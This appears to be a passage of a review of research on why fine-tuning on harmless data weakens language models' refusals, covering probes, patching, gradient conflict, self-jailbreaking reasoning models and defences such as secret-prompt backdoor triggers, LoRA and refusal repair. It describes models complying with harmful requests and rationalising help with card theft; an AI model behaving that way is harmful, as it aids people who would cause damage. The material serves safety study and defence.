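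A second experiment by Fraser and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the data from that of the training process. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the smaller model had written itself, then trained that model on them in the same way as before. It ended up far less harmful than the version trained on the original answers. So the unfamiliar answers contributed to the harm, and the training process alone did not cause most of it.

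Kim and colleagues' results also show that the choice of data matters. They trained Llama 2 on samples from ORCA, another collection of general instructions, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.2%. This result is also an exception to the pattern in the 138-model study, because ORCA is instruction-style data.

That study used a single LoRA recipe, with a batch size of only 8. If Kim and colleagues are right, gentler settings would have lowered some of its figures, though the published runs don't show by how much. But the same recipe left refusals almost intact after most of the task-style training. Harsh settings seem to increase the damage from data that already weakens refusals, and to have much less effect with other data.

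### Training agents on harmless tasks

Developers increasingly fine-tune models to work as *agents*, which carry out tasks by browsing the web, running code or operating other software. The training data usually consists of successful examples of ordinary work. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on such data and tested them on harmful tasks before and after. The table shows four of the results.

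| Model | Type of task | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Hahm and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a loss of safety, which is fair for Llama and Gemini, since both refused much less after fine-tuning. But Qwen refused more web tasks than before while carrying out four times as many harmful ones, and GPT-4o-mini's refusals hardly changed. A harmful task counts as carried out only if the agent succeeds at it, and fine-tuning made all these models better at completing tasks. Much of the rise for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini therefore probably reflects greater skill rather than greater willingness. Safety is worse either way, but restoring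 refusals would address only one of the causes.

Some safety training is more durable. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to act safely, and then trained them to be helpful. The method was direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The share of the safety gain that survived is

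persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help),

where S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 would mean that the second round of training did no harm, and 0 that it wiped out the whole gain. The result was 0.84.

Safety means something different here, though, because most of the test tasks were legitimate requests that called for care, such as freeing up disk space without deleting important files, and refusing was often the wrong response. The models did badly on these tasks at first, so the experiment tested how well newly added caution lasted, not how well the developers' built-in refusals did. The training method also limits how far a model can move from its starting point, which may have helped the caution last. Plaut presents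 the finding as adding to the work on refusals, not contradicting it.

### Larger models and hosted services

Evidence about larger models is thin. The 138-model study includes three sizes of Qwen3, and instruction-style data did less damage to the larger ones. Median harmful compliance after LoRA training was 26.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 18.1% for the 14-billion model and 16.3% for the 32-billion model. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and their developer did not align them all in the same way. The two smaller models were distilled from larger Qwen3 models, while the 32-billion model had its own post-training.

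A test on Llama 3.3 70B suggests that large models also have this problem, although it measured information leaks rather than refusals. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes training the model on harmless examples of tool use, then placing it in a fictional scenario where it could leak information. It did so in 15.5% of trials, compared with 4.6% before the training.

Cao and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters and no fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. They tried one 8-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, but it almost stopped reasoning after instruction-style training, so its answers before and after were not comparable. Many leading models now reason at length, and it is uncertain how closely they would follow the pattern.

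Hosted models are harder to study because the provider may add protections that customers cannot see. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave fewer harmful answers after training on Alpaca or Dolly. They suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into its fine-tuning service, and the training log did show a safety evaluation. Hahm and colleagues also found that the same model's refusals barely changed after agent training. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google hosts, lost most of its refusals in the same test, so hosting alone does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing. Such safeguards also may not stop someone who is trying to remove refusals. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that three hosted models became less safe after deliberate training on data with no harmful content.

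## Why do refusals fail while the knowledge stays?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's refusals and leave most of its other abilities in place. Two kinds of knowledge matter here: knowledge of the forbidden subject, which makes the model's answers useful, and the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which it needs to refuse only the harmful ones. Research on the causes has concentrated on this ability, because a repair would have to teach it again if the model had lost it, but would otherwise only have to make the model act on it.

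Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | New training overwrites what safety training taught, including the difference between harmful and harmless requests | The model's internal states no longer separate the two kinds of request |
| Gradient conflict | Some harmless examples push the weights in directions that undo refusals | Refusals mostly survive if the training data leave those examples out |
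| Shallow alignment | Safety training changed mainly the first few words of answers, and new training changes them again | Most of the change is in the opening words, and protecting them protects refusals |
| Broken link | The model still registers that a request is harmful, but this no longer leads to a refusal | Internal states separate the requests as before, and change only where the model prepares its answer |

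These explanations can overlap. Gradient conflict is about which examples do the damage, while the others are about what the damage is. Shallow alignment and a broken link could also both be true, since a refusal normally has to take effect in the opening words of a response.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested forgetting as a possible cause when they first reported the effect in 2023 but, as Cao and colleagues point out, did not test it.

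### The first few words of an answer

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Refusals tend to start in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. They call alignment *shallow* when it changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's answers.

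A little arithmetic shows why shallow alignment can look complete. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

If safety training pushes the first factor down to 0, the product is 0 even if the second factor is still 1. Such a model would pass an ordinary safety test, although training had not changed how it would continue a harmful answer.

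Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 2 and Gemma without safety training by making their answers begin with a refusal phrase. Harmful compliance fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The models had learned in pre-training that text opening with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

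Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that start to help and then refuse. A model trained with rewards on its own answers soon opens with a refusal to nearly every harmful request, so training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

This also suggests how harmless data could weaken refusals. Aligned models learn to begin their answers to ordinary requests with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in many fine-tuning datasets start directly with the answer. The model gives these direct openings a low probability, so fine-tuning makes its largest corrections at the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these corrections also disrupt the openings of refusals.

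The timing fits this explanation, because most of the rise in harmful compliance came early in training. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to write database queries, harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten updates, and reached only 14.9% after more than 600. With training on dialogue summaries, it was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% at the end.

If this explanation is right, limiting changes to the model's predictions for the first few tokens should preserve refusals. The researchers changed the training objective so that predictions for the first five tokens could not change much. Under ordinary training, compliance ended at 23.4% for summaries and 15.4% for database queries. With the new objective, it ended at 3.2% for both datasets, and the model learned its new tasks almost as well.

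That evidence may be weaker than it looks, because the protected runs also had a *warm-up*, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates. Ordinary training with the same warm-up gave 3.8% and 3.3%, so with harmless data the warm-up alone could account for nearly all the improvement. With 100 openly harmful examples, however, a warm-up alone left compliance at 89.4%, and adding the constraint cut it to 4.6%.

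The experiment shows that the opening tokens matter when someone trains on harmful data. For harmless data, it mainly shows that large early updates are risky, which fits Kim and colleagues' argument about training settings. A warm-up does not guarantee that a model keeps its refusals. Cao and colleagues used a warm-up of about six updates in their LoRA runs, and most of the models they trained on general instructions still lost many of their refusals.

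### Reading a model's internal states

Compliance rates record only what a model writes. To find out whether it still distinguishes harmful requests, researchers examine its *hidden states*. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that works on such a list:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

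Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the hidden state. Researchers choose the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b by fitting the probe to requests they have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe classifies a request as harmful if its score is above a threshold. A probe this simple can distinguish the two kinds of request only if the model's processing has already separated them clearly in the hidden state.

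The probe's result depends on which token it reads. Chat software wraps each request in a template that adds a few marker tokens to signal the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last of these markers.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's hidden states at the end of the request with those at the end of the chat template. The states for harmful requests clustered together at the end of the request, even when the model went on to answer. At the end of the template, the states clustered by whether the model refused or answered, so harmful requests that it answered lay close to harmless ones.

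They also tested whether the two signals had different effects, using *steering*, which adds a chosen set of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although it made the model refuse ordinary requests. A model's inclination to refuse can therefore be partly independent of its assessment of harm, as the broken-link explanation requires.

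### One set of probes, 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues used the same two reading positions to test what harmless fine-tuning changes. They fitted probes at every layer of their eight aligned models, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to the 138 fine-tuned versions, using another 288 requests of each kind. They could therefore test whether the information was still there in the same form, whereas probes refitted to each fine-tuned model would show only that it was still there in some form.

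They report two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other measure is how far apart the two groups of scores are:

separation = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores within the groups

The share of separation that a fine-tuned model keeps is its separation divided by that of the original aligned model. A value of 1 means the probe works as well as it did before fine-tuning.

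| | End of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median separation kept, models with weakened refusals | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median separation kept, models whose refusals held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUROC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold, models with weakened refusals | At most 3% | 39% (median) |

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well on the fine-tuned models as on the originals, even on a model that complied with more than 90% of harmful requests. But just before the answer, models with weakened refusals had lost well over half the separation.

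Harmful requests moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a request for help with a bank robbery after training on Alpaca but refused it after training on school mathematics. On a scale where the average harmless request is at 0 and the average harmful one at 1, this request, measured just before the answer, was at 1.02 before fine-tuning, 0.52 after Alpaca and 1.01 after the mathematics.

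Requests that a model answered had usually drifted further than those it refused. In models with weakened refusals, the median position just before the answer was 0.39 for answered requests and 0.62 for harmful requests that the model still refused. This is only a tendency, since one request fell from 0.97 to 0.30 and the model still refused it.

The internal change also came early. In the LoRA runs that Cao and colleagues checked during training, the models that ended with weakened refusals retained a median of 50% of their original separation after 25 of the 200 updates, close to the final 45%. By then, harmful compliance had completed less than half of its eventual rise.

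This evidence counts against the simple forgetting explanation, which predicts a loss at the end of the request, and fits a broken link much better. But it is weaker than an AUROC of 0.9987 suggests.

Part of the near-perfect score comes from the test material, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and a probe could rely partly on differences in style. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, AUROCs fell to between 0.83 and 0.96, even on the aligned models. On these requests, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. The separation still falls more just before the answer, but it now also falls at the end of the request.

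Fine-tuning also disturbs information unrelated to harm at the last position before the answer. As a control, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe for whether a request was longer than usual. Its separation there fell to 0.58 in models with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others. The harmfulness reading tracked refusals much more closely than the length reading did, so general disturbance explains only part of the change.

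Fine-tuning had rearranged some of the information that the frozen probes could no longer detect, rather than removing it. When the researchers fitted new probes to each fine-tuned model, the models with weakened refusals kept 0.67 of the separation just before the answer, compared with 0.38 when measured with the frozen probes.

The distinction between harmful and harmless prompts that survives fine-tuning comes mostly from pre-training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fitted probes to three models that had never had safety training. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the models' aligned counterparts. The distinction's survival therefore shows that fine-tuning preserved something the model had before it learned to refuse, but not that it preserved everything safety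 training added.

The main limitation of a probe is that it could read harmfulness from numbers inside the model that play no part in the decision to refuse. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position, and the drift before the answer might cause the weaker refusals or merely accompany them.

### Why a small change to the weights can matter so much

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked in the models' weights for the cause of refusal failures. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until neither complied with any of their harmful test requests. They then fully fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless Alpaca examples for five epochs, which raised compliance to between 59.6% and 85.7%. LoRA training on the same amount of data raised it only to between 0.1% and 24.5%.

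They describe the loss of general ability as mild. That is fair for the Qwen models, which lost 3 to 5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The Llama models lost 14 to 16 points, and after training on 5,000 examples they scored 28% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Knowledge survives harmless fine-tuning better than refusals do, but harsh training can destroy it too, and such a model would have little accurate information to reveal.

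To explain the difference, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive each behaviour is to changes in the weights. The *Fisher matrix* describes this sensitivity. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, which is a list showing how much that log-probability would change if each weight moved slightly. The Fisher matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over many requests and answers. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the resulting shift in the model's behaviour is approximately

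shift ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction with an eigenvalue λ. Moving the weights a distance α along an eigenvector shifts the behaviour by ½λα². With α = 0.1, the shift is 0.5 along a direction with λ = 100, but only 0.005 along one with λ = 1. Guo and colleagues call the largest λ the *sharpness*.

F was estimated separately for each part of each layer of the Llama model. The safety estimate used 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and the knowledge estimate used 100 science questions paired with correct answers.

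Refusals depended on fewer directions than science answers did. The single most sensitive direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27.1% for science answers. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the model already represents harmful content internally, so safety training only has to direct those representations to a refusal instead of an answer, and a narrow pathway can do that. Science questions, by contrast, need many different answers. But the similarity of refusals to one another could also bias the measurement, because their gradients may line up for that reason alone.

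Harmless fine-tuning then raised the sharpness for refusals 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer, but lowered it in most of the middle layers. The same kind of training raised last-layer sharpness for the science task only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final step, from recognising harm to refusing, becomes fragile after fine-tuning, while the model's knowledge does not.

However, the 11.2-fold rise could partly result from weaker refusals. The sharpness estimate uses fixed refusals as its target answers, and gradients for a target generally grow as the model gives it less probability. A model that has stopped refusing, for whatever reason, would therefore tend to show higher sharpness. This does not explain why the rise was concentrated in the last layers, so the measurement still gives some information about where the change appears.

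### Replacing part of a damaged model

*Activation patching* can test causes more directly than a probe because it changes the model's hidden states and measures the effect. Guo and colleagues ran the same harmful request through a safe model and its fine-tuned version. At the point where the answer begins, they replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state at one layer with the safe model's, then let the remaining layers run as usual.

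They measured the margin between refusal and compliance, which is the score of the most favoured refusal word minus that of the most favoured compliance word. The effect of a patch is

effect = (margin after patching − margin of the fine-tuned model) / (margin of the safe model − margin of the fine-tuned model).

An effect of 1 means the patch restored the whole margin. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of it. The reverse patch, which put the fine-tuned model's last-layer state into the safe model, made the margin negative, so compliance became the favoured response.

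The 96.9% is weak evidence of where the damage started. After the last layer, only a rescaling step and the conversion into word scores remain. Replacing the entire state at that point supplies a nearly finished decision, so the result would be close to 100% wherever the damage had started. The patches at earlier layers are more informative because they restored less. If only the early layers were damaged, a healthy state inserted halfway through should have led to a refusal. Something in the later layers was therefore still favouring compliance.

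Other evidence places the change across a wider range of layers. In the 138-model study, the harmfulness readings of models with weak and intact refusals began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues used 100 openly harmful examples instead of harmless ones, and patched a layer throughout the answer, not just at its start. Patching at layer 15 of 32 restored refusals in Llama-3.1-8B.

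Lee and colleagues then tested whether protecting the early layers would preserve refusals. They locked the first 18 layers and repeated the harmful training. Refusals still almost disappeared, and the depth at which patching restored them moved to layers 27 and 28. So patching can show where a healthy state is enough to restore refusals in one damaged model, but changes to other layers may cause the same damage.

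Guo and colleagues give another reason to think that the model's knowledge of harm survives fine-tuning. Starting the fine-tuned Llama models' answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They reason that a fixed phrase teaches the model nothing about safety, so the knowledge must still be there. But the earlier experiment with Llama 2 and Gemma showed that models with no safety training also become much safer when their answers start with a refusal. The recovery may therefore happen simply because text that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one. This result supports shallow alignment at least as well as it supports intact knowledge of harm.

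### Do conflicting examples cause the damage?

Each training example has a gradient that determines how it changes the model's weights. Two gradients conflict when a step that improves one task makes another worse. According to the gradient-conflict explanation, some harmless examples have gradients that conflict with refusing, and these examples cause most of the loss of refusals. The results of He et al. seem to support this, since training on 100 examples they chose from Alpaca weakened refusals far more than training on 100 random ones.

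The explanation also implies that examples with little conflict should be fairly safe. If random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples all did similar damage, conflict could make matters worse but could hardly be the main cause, because refusals would fail without it. Guo and colleagues say that this is what they found. Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B, which compare random with low-conflict examples under two published ranking methods, are more mixed:

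| Version of the model | 100 random examples | 100 low-conflict examples, one method | 100 low-conflict examples, other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples led to less compliance with harmful requests in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 percentage points, so calling the damage "comparable" is an overstatement. Yet compliance still exceeded 50% every time, up from 6.2% for the released model and 0% for the others. The figures better support the paper's later, more careful claim that conflict affects how severe the damage is but that refusals can collapse with little conflict.

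This need not contradict He and colleagues' results. In their tests, random examples did fairly little damage, so chosen examples could do much more. Guo and colleagues' training was harsh enough for random examples to remove most refusals. The choice of data may matter most when the training is gentle.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why low-conflict data could still do harm. Unrelated training can plainly weaken safety, even though a random change to the weights should barely affect it. If safety depends on d directions out of n, only about d/n of the squared length of a random change falls in those directions. With 10 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 800 million.

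Their answer is that a gradient changes as the weights move. Training may start out in a direction that has nothing to do with safety, but the curvature of the training objective can bend its path towards the sensitive directions. If γ measures the strength of this bending and t is training time, the movement along the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to γt². The damage grows with the square of that movement, multiplied by the curvature λ of the sensitive directions, which gives

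damage ∝ λγ²t⁴.

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. A test for conflict at the start of training would miss this damage because the conflict develops later.

The result holds only early in training and under particular conditions, including an idealised starting model that already meets its safety goals exactly. It also concerns the probability of good answers, not compliance rates. Still, measured compliance doesn't rise much like a fourth power. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise in compliance only doubled between 25 and 50 updates, then levelled off. Springer and colleagues call the fragility an intrinsic property of training, but nearly all the models that Cao and colleagues trained on narrow tasks kept their refusals. The theory can allow for this if γ is close to zero for those tasks, so its usefulness depends on whether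 anyone can measure γ before training.

### Models that talk themselves into complying

Refusals can also fail when a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models further trained on mathematics, science or programming to improve their reasoning. Given an openly harmful request, these models often wrote their own justification for helping and then complied, although the user had offered none. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Others described a request as hypothetical or educational.

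Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests. A language model scored the final answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful compliance. The reasoning models complied with 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the models they were built from. One useful detail was enough for a score of 2, so many of these answers may have offered little help.

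The rates are still striking compared with the results of ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, which left refusals intact in most of the models Cao and colleagues tested. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, rather than just produce a short solution. One of the models in Yong and Bach's study had this training on only 1,000 examples.

The researchers used GPT-5 to find sentences in which a model rationalised helping, a behaviour called self-jailbreaking. In a check against 250 chains of reasoning that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 detected 93.0% of those containing such a sentence. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the cases in which a model complied, so compliance in the remaining cases must have other causes.

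The models retained at least some ability to recognise harm. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, they acknowledged in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models to label the requests safe or unsafe, the models chose "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The labelling test is weaker evidence than it appears, because every request was harmful and a model that always replied "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

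Yong and Bach then searched the hidden states of one 7-billion-parameter model for directions corresponding to compliance and perceived harmfulness. Reasoning training had moved the model strongly towards compliance even before it wrote any reasoning. Each rationalising sentence then raised the compliance score by a further 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9.

To check that the content of these sentences was responsible, the researchers had the model rewrite each one until it no longer contained an excuse, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. The rewritten sentences hardly moved either score (−0.2 for compliance and 0.1 for perceived harmfulness). This is stronger evidence than a probe reading alone, but it shows an effect on internal scores, not on whether the model finally refused. Steering provided some evidence about refusals, since the model refused more often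 when the researchers pushed perceived harmfulness back up after a rationalising sentence.

In the frozen-probe study, the harmfulness measured at the end of the request stayed stable while the model's tendency to refuse changed. But in a reasoning model, perceived harmfulness can also fall as the model writes. A check on the request alone could therefore correctly detect harm that the model later discounts as it reasons.

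However, excuses alone are not enough to produce a harmful answer. Yong and Bach trained another version of the same model with a small number of safety examples added to its reasoning data, and it refused nearly all the harmful requests. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. The added examples had made the model less likely to comply, even when it had reasoned partway towards helping.

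## What protects a model that will be fine-tuned?

Checking the training data and removing anything harmful guards against the most damaging kind of fine-tuning, but it can't be enough, because data that weaken refusals may contain nothing harmful. He and colleagues removed the openly harmful entries from Alpaca and still found 100 examples that raised Llama 2's harmful compliance from 0% to 71.0%.

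A more ambitious screen would flag examples whose gradients conflict with refusing, whatever their subject, but experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that this would reduce the damage without preventing it. Narrow, task-style data, such as exam questions, are usually safer, but a company can't train a general assistant on such data alone.

Other defences change the training, repair the model afterwards, or limit what it knows beforehand. Safer training and later repairs mainly help developers who want to keep a model's refusals. If someone wants to remove the refusals from an open-weight model, its only protection is what the developer built into the weights before release.

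### Mixing in safety examples

A *safety example* pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Adding safety examples to the customer's data helps the model keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, but it can take many of them.

*BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to make a very small number of safety examples more effective. It adapts the backdoor attack, in which someone plants a few training examples that make a model behave differently whenever a particular trigger appears. Here the provider plants the trigger, and it makes the model refuse harmful requests.

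The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens and puts it in front of the safety examples, but not the customer's own examples. Training then minimises

loss = − Σ log P(customer's answer | customer's request) − Σ log P(refusal | secret prompt + harmful request).

The first sum runs over the customer's examples and the second over the safety examples. The model learns to associate the secret prompt with refusing harmful requests. After deployment, the provider adds the prompt to every conversation, where customers can't see it.

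Wang and colleagues tested this on models they also trained on 100 openly harmful examples. They used 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that contained no stock refusal phrase.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
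| With 11 safety examples tied to the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The secret prompt made the same number of examples far more effective, and the models did about as well on general tests as they did without the defence. It also makes each request 150 tokens longer, which slightly raises the cost of running the model.

These results may not transfer fully to accidental damage. The safety examples covered the same 11 categories as the test, so the test doesn't measure how well the method handles other kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful examples may have helped the defence by showing the model complying when the secret prompt was absent. Harmless data would not provide that contrast. The method also works only if the provider controls both the training and the finished model. Anyone running an open-weight model could leave the prompt out.

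For models that reason before they answer, a small number of ordinary safety examples may be enough to keep them refusing harmful requests. Yong and Bach added 50 such examples to a training set of 1,000 science and reasoning problems. Each example showed reasoning about a request under a written safety policy, followed by a response. The trained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on the safety tests, and its mathematics and science scores did not drop.

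That remedy takes little effort for developers who publish reasoning models, many of whom train only for ability. Yong and Bach's examples may have worked better than the 11 that did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo because of their content as well as their number. It also helped that nothing else in Yong and Bach's training data rewarded harmful answers.

### Limiting how far training moves the model

Another approach is to restrict the changes that fine-tuning can make. LoRA trains only a small correction to the original weights to save computing power, and restricts these changes as a side effect. Guo and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM).

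Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L(θ) low. ASAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

minimise over θ: the largest value of L(θ + ε) for any small change ε.

The method sets the permitted change to each weight according to that weight's size. It is meant to make training settle in a flat region, where small further changes to the weights have little effect on the model's behaviour. Each update needs two gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes about twice as much computation.

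The table shows harmful compliance after training on harmless Alpaca examples. It was 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen beforehand.

| Model | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |

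LoRA protected both models well with only 100 examples. With 5,000, Llama lost much of that protection, though Qwen stayed close to where it had started. Guo and colleagues say that LoRA and ASAM both substantially suppress the early loss of refusals, but this overstates the effect of ASAM, which left Llama complying with nearly two thirds of harmful requests. The methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the updates.

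LoRA preserved knowledge much better than full fine-tuning. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 65.3% after LoRA training on 5,000 examples, compared with 28.0% after full fine-tuning.

LoRA is therefore a sensible default for a developer with a small dataset, and it costs less than full fine-tuning. But it doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its refusals. In the 138-model study, most of the models that lost refusals were trained with LoRA, on just 1,600 examples each. Gentler training settings can reduce the damage further, as Kim and colleagues found, but a developer still has to check the result.

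### Repairing refusals and testing the result

Refusals are easy to restore after harmless fine-tuning, probably because the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 10 safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% in models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

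A few safety examples given after the harmless fine-tuning protected the model more than the 10,000 or so that one version of Llama had received beforehand. A repair may therefore not survive the next round of fine-tuning, so the developer might have to repeat it each time.

The repair usually changed scores on tests of general ability only slightly, and some scores rose. The largest loss was 10.6 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in one fully fine-tuned version of Llama. But these tests don't show whether a repaired model has started to refuse reasonable requests. A model that refused everything would also have 0% harmful compliance, so a developer should also test the repaired model on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

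The developer also needs to test the exact model that people will use, because the random seed can affect whether fine-tuning weakens refusals. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Cao and colleagues trained with LoRA, at least one run weakened refusals by 10 percentage points or more while another did not.

Cao and colleagues' probes could make some of this testing cheaper. Reading a fine-tuned model's internal state just before it answers takes one pass through the model for each test request, with no need to generate an answer or pay for a judge. Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, the probe's reading tracked the loss of refusals closely, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the versions with the weakest readings were always those with the greatest loss.)

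The probe reading can't serve as a pass mark for all models, because the same level means different things in different models. Versions of Qwen3-32B that had clearly lost refusals kept 57% to 76% of the model's original separation between harmful and harmless requests. Some versions of Gemma kept only 42% to 50%, even though their harmful compliance had risen by no more than 8 points. A developer could use the probe to choose the most promising of several training runs, and then test that one properly.

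A probe could also monitor a model in use. A probe that reads the end of the request could keep working even if the model stopped refusing, because that reading survives harmless fine-tuning. But at its original threshold, the probe flagged only 27–51% of harmful requests from new sources, even in the aligned models. Moving it to just before the answer raised this to 97–99%, but it then also flagged 47–83% of harmless requests that people had written to look harmful. A provider would have to recalibrate the monitor on realistic traffic before relying on it.

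### What a hosted service can enforce

A hosted fine-tuning service can impose safeguards on a customer who doesn't want them. The provider can add safety examples, choose the training settings, test the finished model and refuse to release it.

Outsiders can see little of what providers check. GPT-4o-mini's training log included a safety evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI was checking more than the uploaded data. But Gemini 2.0 Flash lost refusals after fine-tuning, so customers can't assume that a provider will prevent this. Both results date from 2025 and predate many current services.

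For an honest customer, the practical safeguard is an independent safety test before releasing the model publicly. A provider worried about dishonest customers has a harder task, because its tests must anticipate requests that those customers will make only later.

### Removing dangerous knowledge after training

Keeping a model's refusals matters less if the model doesn't know anything dangerous. *Unlearning* tries to achieve this by further training. The developer chooses a *forget set*, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a *retain set*, which represents what the model should still know. Many methods minimise a combination of two losses:

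total loss = α × forget loss + β × retain loss,

where α and β set the balance between forgetting and remembering. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, lowering the forget loss makes the text in the forget set less probable. Other methods push the model's internal states towards random values when it reads such text. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would be more reliable, but it is far too expensive to do for every request.

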